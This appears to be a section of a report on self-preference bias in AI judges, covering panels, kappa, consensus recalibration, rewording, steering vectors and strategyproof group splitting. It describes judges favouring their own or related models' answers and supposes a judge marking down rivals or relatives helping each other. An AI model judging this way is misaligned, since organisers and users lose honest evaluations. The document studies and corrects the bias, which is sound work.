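A full audit isn't very expensive. If ten models each judge all ten models' answers to 500 prompts, pair by pair and in both orders, they produce 450,000 verdicts. Soumik's *Judging the Judges* reports costs of about $0.001 per verdict for a cheap judge and $0.015 for a stronger one, so the total would be between $450 and $6,750. Scoring each answer separately takes only 50,000 verdicts, or about $50 to $750.

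### Google's guidance

In October 2026 Google published advice on auditing model judges. Lagonsin says the advice is to check that the judge is stable, compare its judgments with people's, and use more than one judge.

An organiser can check whether a judge's scores are stable by running it several times on the same text. If the scores vary widely, that suggests the rubric is ambiguous. This test can't detect self-preference, because a judge may overrate its own work by the same amount every time.

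For comparing a judge with human graders, Google recommends a measure that corrects for chance agreement. Suppose 90 of 100 answers are acceptable. A judge that passes everything agrees with human graders 90% of the time but catches no errors. Another judge catches five of the ten bad answers and wrongly fails five good ones, so it also agrees 90% of the time. *Cohen's kappa* scores the second judge higher. Like CAPA, it divides the agreement beyond chance by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance.

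If people pass 90% of answers, a judge that passes everything agrees with them 90% of the time. Chance alone would produce that much agreement, so the judge's kappa is (0.90 − 0.90)/0.10 = 0. A second judge also agrees with people 90% of the time, but it passes only 90% of answers. Its chance agreement is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, so its kappa is (0.90 − 0.82)/0.18, or about 0.44. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) note in *Reliability without Validity*, which covers 21 judges from nine providers, that organisers usually rely on raw agreement, which makes judges look better at telling good answers from bad than they are.

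A judge can have a high kappa and still favour its own answers. If it is one of 20 contestants, its own answers make up 5% of the sample, so marking them too generously will barely change the overall kappa. The organiser should calculate the judge's agreement with people separately for its own answers, answers from related models and all other answers.

Google's last recommendation covers two methods. The first is to give each judge a single criterion, such as accuracy or tone, so that neat formatting can't raise the mark for accuracy. Yang and colleagues tested something similar by having one judge assess five qualities separately, and the bias fell by about a third on average. The second method is to have at least two different models judge the same output and to treat disagreement between them as a warning sign.

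### Panels from several families

Using a panel of judges reduces the effect of self-preference. If one judge overrates itself by *b* points and the organiser averages the scores of *n* judges, that judge's own final score rises by *b*/*n* points. With a panel of three, a six-point bias adds two points.

*Replacing Judges with Juries* tested a panel of three small models, Cohere's Command R, Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku and OpenAI's GPT-3.5, against GPT-4 as a single judge. On three sets of factual questions, the panel's kappa with human graders was 0.76, 0.91 and 0.87, compared with 0.63, 0.84 and 0.83 for GPT-4. Running the panel cost between a seventh and an eighth as much as running GPT-4 Turbo.

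Some of GPT-4's deficit came from its prompt. Telling it not to overthink raised its kappa on the first set of questions from 0.63 to 0.73. Haiku alone did nearly as well as the panel, with kappas of 0.75, 0.89 and 0.87. But an organiser usually doesn't know in advance which judge will be best, and a panel avoids having to guess.

The Cohere researchers also compared the accuracy scores each contestant received from each judge with those it received from people. On one dataset, the gap between the two had a standard deviation across contestants of 2.2 points for the panel and 6.1 for GPT-3.5, the least even-handed judge. On another, contestants that also served as judges scored themselves more generously than any other judge did.

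More judges help less if they make the same mistakes. When the errors of *n* equally good judges have an average correlation of *r*, the panel is worth

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*)

independent judges. With a correlation of 0.5, five judges are worth about 1.7 and a hundred are worth just under two. Podkopaev (2026), in *When LLM judges agree, should we believe them?*, therefore recommends giving less weight to judges whose verdicts are highly correlated. That prevents three similar models from outvoting two different ones. It could also reduce the weight of good judges, because two judges that are usually right will usually agree.

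Averages are also sensitive to a single bad judge. *RoPoLL* (2026) proves that if some judges fail in arbitrary ways, they can cause unlimited error in a plain average. On a fixed scale the error is limited, but it can still change who wins. If four judges give a contestant a 6 and it gives itself a 10, the average is 6.8, enough to beat a rival that deserves 6.5, while the median is still 6. But a median offers little protection when several judges come from the same family or share a taste.

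A small amount of human grading may help more than extra judges. In AICET's *LLM-As-a-Judge Evaluations*, a team at the National University of Singapore used five human-labelled datasets to estimate each judge's bias and correct for it. The largest error in its estimates of model quality fell to 1.2%, about half the largest error from its best 14-model panel. Unlike voting, this method can correct a bias that all the judges share, if the human labels are good and the bias is similar on new questions.

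### Recalibration by consensus

An organiser without human labels could correct each judge towards the average of all the judges. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *UDA*, did this by changing how verdicts affect Elo ratings. After a comparison, the usual rule is

new rating = old rating + *K* × (result − expected result)

The result is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and *K* sets how far one verdict can move the rating. With *K* = 32, a win over an equally rated contestant adds 32 × (1 − 0.5) = 16 points to the winner's rating.

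In UDA, a small neural network sets *K* and softens the result separately for each comparison. It receives numerical summaries of the two answers and of the judge's own answer to the same prompt. If the winning answer closely resembles the judge's own, the network might lower *K* to 10 and count the result as 0.6 of a win, so the winner gains one point instead of 16. The researchers trained the network to bring each judge's ratings closer to the consensus, without using data on which answers people preferred.

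Ten models answered 500 prompts and judged one another to provide the training data. The researchers tested the network on 100 new prompts that people had also judged. Before the correction, the judges rated themselves from 21% below to 56% above the average rating from the others. Afterwards, the range was 15% below to 4% above. The average correlation between a judge's ratings and people's rose from 0.65 to 0.81.

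Averaging the ten judges' uncorrected ratings did better still, with a correlation of 0.89. An organiser that already has verdicts from all ten should use the plain average. The correction could be useful for an organiser that trains the network once and then pays for only one or two judges per contest. These correlations are imprecise because they come from only ten contestants. The judges were also the same ten models in training and testing.

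The researchers also trained a version without information about the judge's own answer. The judges then agreed with one another slightly more than under the full method, but their average correlation with people fell to 0.51, lower than with no correction. Zhang and colleagues call this a "false consensus", and it is a good reason not to treat agreement among judges as evidence of accuracy.

The researchers acknowledge that consensus also cannot remove a bias that the judges share. Suppose three judges' scores for a contestant are off by +3, +1 and −1 points, for an average error of +1. Moving each score halfway to the average changes the errors to +2, +1 and 0. The total size of the errors falls from 5 to 3, but the judges still overrate the contestant by 1 point on average.

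### Hiding the author by rewording

Removing names doesn't stop a judge from responding to familiar wording. Mahbub and Feng (2025), in *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, tried changing the wording. Models answered multiple-choice questions about long passages and gave a short reason for each choice. The judge then compared its own answer with a rival's, once in each order. The researchers kept only verdicts that were the same in both orders, on pairs with exactly one correct answer.

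An outside model, Llama 3.3-70B, replaced two words in the judge's answer with synonyms. The table shows the effect on four of the nine judges. The accuracy figures cover only cases where the judge's own answer was wrong.

| Judge | Picked the correct rival, before | After | Recognised its own answers, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 26.8% | 33.5% | 8.3% | 7.1% |
| Kimi-K2 | 28.8% | 32.2% | 67.0% | 65.9% |
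| GPT-oss-20B | 28.3% | 31.4% | 76.2% | 72.9% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 60.6% | 63.9% | 46.2% | 42.8% |

Swapping in two synonyms improved the accuracy of all four judges by three to seven points, a large gain for such a small change. But three of the four still chose their own wrong answer about two-thirds of the time. Some of those errors probably come from ordinary bad judging, which rewording can't fix.

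To check whether the swaps worked by making the answers worse, the researchers had 30 people compare the original and reworded versions of 500 answers. The readers found no difference in quality. The swaps also had much less effect on judges that hadn't written the answer.

Mahbub and Feng conclude that the synonym swaps work by making it harder for a judge to recognise its own answers. The table only weakly supports this. Mistral Small gained the most accuracy, but it rarely recognised its own answers even before the swaps, and its recognition rate fell by only about one point. Familiarity could explain the results just as well, because an unexpected synonym makes a text less predictable to the model that wrote it.

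The method had little effect on accuracy across all verdicts, including those where the judge's own answer was the correct one. Accuracy rose for six of the nine judges and fell for three, with an average gain of about 0.8 points. DeepSeek-V3, which had overestimated its own win rate by seven points, became 2.8 points less accurate. The researchers replaced words with synonyms only in the judge's own answer. An organiser would probably want to treat all contestants alike, but nobody has tested whether the method works when every answer is changed this way.

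Rewording also helped with code. An outside model restyled programs by two Llama models without changing what the programs output. When Llama 3.3-70B's own program was wrong, it picked a rival's correct program 48% of the time after restyling, up from 32%, averaged over six opponents. For Llama 3.1-70B, the rate rose from 25% to 30%. Some opponents seem to have supplied only a handful of cases.

### Why the preference returned

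Judges chose their own wrong answers more often after they paraphrased the rival's answer into their own style. They also became better at recognising which answer was theirs. The paraphrasing was meant to reduce the bias more than swapping in two synonyms does, by removing every difference in style.

The researchers' explanation is that a judge can favour an answer for its style or because it agrees with the conclusion. For example, a rival's clear, well-written case for boiling a runny egg for six minutes might win over a judge that believes it takes ten. Once the rival's answer and the judge's own sound alike, the most obvious difference left is the number, and the judge picks the one it believes. Rewording cannot hide that difference, because the judge has to see the conclusion to assess it.

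The paraphrasing may also have weakened the rival's argument, since a model that judges six minutes to be wrong might not restate the case for it well. The published quality checks seem to cover only the synonym swaps.

The researchers compared the two influences by pairing the judge's chosen option with a reason written by the rival, and the rival's option with a reason written by the judge. The three stronger models became more likely to pick the correct option when they had written the reason for it, while the two weaker ones tended to prefer the rival's reasoning. The researchers take this as evidence that strong models favour their own style more than weak ones do. But strong models probably also write better reasons than their rivals, and weak models worse ones, so all five may just have preferred the better reason.

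An organiser who wants to reword answers should therefore use a model that is neither a judge nor a contestant. Li and colleagues had another model reword their student models' answers, which removed only part of the bias. Converting every answer to plain text is simpler and takes almost no effort. Soumik found that five judges' style preferences, mostly for headings and bullet points over plain prose, were much stronger than their position bias. The conversion is unfair, though, if formatting is part of the task.

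### Changing the judge's activations

A model's *activations* are the numbers that its layers calculate as it processes text. Adding a fixed set of numbers, called a *steering vector*, to one layer can change the model's behaviour without retraining it. Barzdukas, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Mirror*, looked for a vector that would reduce self-preference in Llama 3.1-8B. The simplest version was

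vector = (average activations in unbiased cases) − (average activations in biased cases)

They also tried finding a vector by repeated adjustment, which needed far fewer examples. Llama compared its own summaries of news articles with GPT-3.5's, and a panel of three other models decided which summary was better. The table shows how many of Llama's votes each method reversed. It includes *DPO*, a form of extra training on pairs of preferred and rejected verdicts.

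| Method | Undeserved votes for itself | Deserved votes for itself | Correct votes for GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average-difference vector, authors hidden | 97% | 87% | 23% |
| Average-difference vector, authors named | 97% | 93% | 20% |
| Adjusted vector, authors hidden | 97% | 47% | 50% |
| Adjusted vector, authors named | 23% | 78% | 83% |
| DPO | 49% | 11% | 8% |

The paper's headline result is the 97%, but the average-difference vectors also reversed about nine in ten of the votes that Llama's summaries deserved, so they mostly made Llama vote against itself. Suppose a judge casts 20 undeserved votes for itself, 40 deserved ones and 40 correct votes for its rival, so 80 of its 100 votes are right. If the judge isn't told who wrote each summary, the average-difference vector would leave only about 55 right. DPO would raise the number to about 82, although the researchers seem to have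 trained it on the same kinds of cases they tested it on, perhaps even the same ones. A written reminder to watch for self-preference corrected none of the undeserved votes.

It is also unclear which votes were undeserved. People who checked the panel's decisions agreed with 84.7% of those that said Llama had deserved its own vote, but with only 43.8% of those that called the vote undeserved. Llama may therefore have been right to choose its own summary in more than half of the cases the panel called undeserved. Reversing every vote in that group would bring Llama's choices closer to the panel's but further from people's.

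Low agreement is expected on these cases, because they are by definition the ones on which two evaluators disagree. An organiser with money for only a few human verdicts could usefully spend some of it on these cases.

Steering also requires access to the model's internals, which developers of closed models don't give to outside organisers. The study tested one small judge against one opponent on one task, so it is better evidence about how models represent self-preference than about how to run a contest.

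### Groups that judge one another

Even if the organiser drops self-scores, a judge can still help itself by marking down its closest rival. In the example at the start of this section, if A gave B a 4 instead of a 7, B's average without self-scores would fall from 7 to 5.5, and A would win. There is little evidence that models do this on purpose, but economists have studied how to prevent it among people.

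A selection rule is *impartial*, or strategyproof, if an entrant cannot change its own chance of selection through what it reports. *Sum of Us* (Alon, Fischer and colleagues, 2009) studies contests in which entrants nominate one another and the organiser wants to choose those with the most nominations. It proves that no impartial rule can guarantee a reasonable result without using chance.

The proof is short when there is one winner. Suppose A and B nominate each other, nobody else has a nomination, and A wins under the rule. If B withdraws its nomination of A, B still can't win, because the nominations an entrant makes mustn't affect its own chances. So B loses even though it is now the only entrant with a nomination.

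Their solution is to split the entrants into groups at random:

1. Assign each entrant to a group by chance.
2. Fix how many winners each group will supply.
3. Ignore all nominations within a group.
4. In each group, choose the entrants with the most nominations from the other groups.

An entrant's report can't affect its own chances, because it only influences who wins in other groups, and the number of places in its own group is fixed regardless of any report. That number must be fixed because, if the organiser compared scores across groups, a judge could help its own group by giving the others low marks.

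The drawback is that the best entrants sometimes lose. With two groups, the winners are guaranteed, on average, at least a quarter of the nominations that the best possible set of winners would have. The guarantee approaches 100% as the number of winning places grows, if the organiser also increases the number of groups. The worst case is a contest with one place and a single nomination. The nominated entrant wins only if its group supplies the winner and its supporter is in the other group, and each condition has about a one-in-two chance of being met.

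Model contests would usually do better than that, because every judge can score every entrant in the other group. But if ten models are randomly split into two groups of five and each group supplies one finalist, the two best models will be in the same group 44% of the time, and the second-best will then miss the final. The method therefore suits a large first round better than choosing a single champion.

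### Relatives in other groups

The guarantee covers an entrant's own chances but not those of its relatives. If a developer enters two models in that ten-model contest, a random split will put them in different groups 56% of the time, and each will judge the other. In Ansari and colleagues' medical study, judges boosted a relative's answers more than four-fifths as much as their own, so most of the bias would remain. A developer that doesn't mind which of its models wins would also benefit if they helped each other.

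The organiser can prevent this by keeping each family in one group. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2018), in *On Strategyproof Conference Peer Review*, developed a version of this approach for academic conferences, where authors also review papers. Their method starts from a list of every conflict of interest, including authorship and shared institutions. It then ensures no reviewer can change the ranking of any paper they have a conflict with.

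To split the entrants this way, the organiser needs groups with no conflicts between them, which may be hard to find among language models. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, for example, is a Qwen model trained on text from a DeepSeek model, so both families would have to be in the same group. If enough developers train on one another's outputs, all the entrants end up in one group, with no other group to judge them.

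Some loss of accuracy is also unavoidable. Xu and colleagues proved that, under mild assumptions, no method can both resist manipulation and always rank one paper above another when every reviewer agrees that it is better. For example, if the organiser reserves first and third place for one group of models and second and fourth for the other, the third-placed model stays below the second-placed one even if every judge thinks it is better.

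Unknown alliances are a bigger problem. Alon and colleagues showed that a rule that must also prevent any two entrants from gaining by cooperating can hardly do better than a lottery. With ten entrants and one winner, such a rule can guarantee at most a ninth of the best possible support, while choosing at random guarantees a tenth. The organiser therefore has to know which entrants are related.

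Splitting the entrants makes the judging impartial only in the sense that a judge's verdicts can't help the judge itself. A judge that is biased towards long answers will still favour them in the other group.

### Matching the remedy to the problem

The right remedy depends on where the bias enters the contest.

| Source of bias | Remedy | Cost or weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Author labels | Remove names | Almost free, but style remains |
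| A judge scores itself or a relative | Drop those scores and adjust for strictness | Fewer verdicts per contestant |
| One judge has unusual tastes | Use a panel from several families | Several verdicts per answer |
| All the judges share a taste | Correct them with human grades | Expensive human work |
| Familiar wording or formatting | Use plain text or an outside model's rewording | May alter the quality of answers |
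| Mistakes in a contestant's answer key | Check answers with a program or independent solvers | Impossible for many open-ended tasks |
| Questions in one model's narrow style | Share the question-setting and filter for variety | Many discarded questions |
| Extra copies of tasks or entrants | Use ratings that discount duplicates | Scores that are harder to explain |
| A judge marks down its rivals | Split the entrants into groups by family | Fewer judges and some misplaced entrants |

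An organiser with a small budget could start by removing contestants' names, running each comparison in both orders and dropping the scores a judge gives to models from its own family. A panel of three inexpensive judges from different developers may cost less than one top model. If the winner stays the same under these changes, more elaborate remedies will probably add little. If the winner changes, the remaining money is best spent on having people grade the leading contestants' answers, because only a few ranks are in doubt and the models' verdicts can't settle them.
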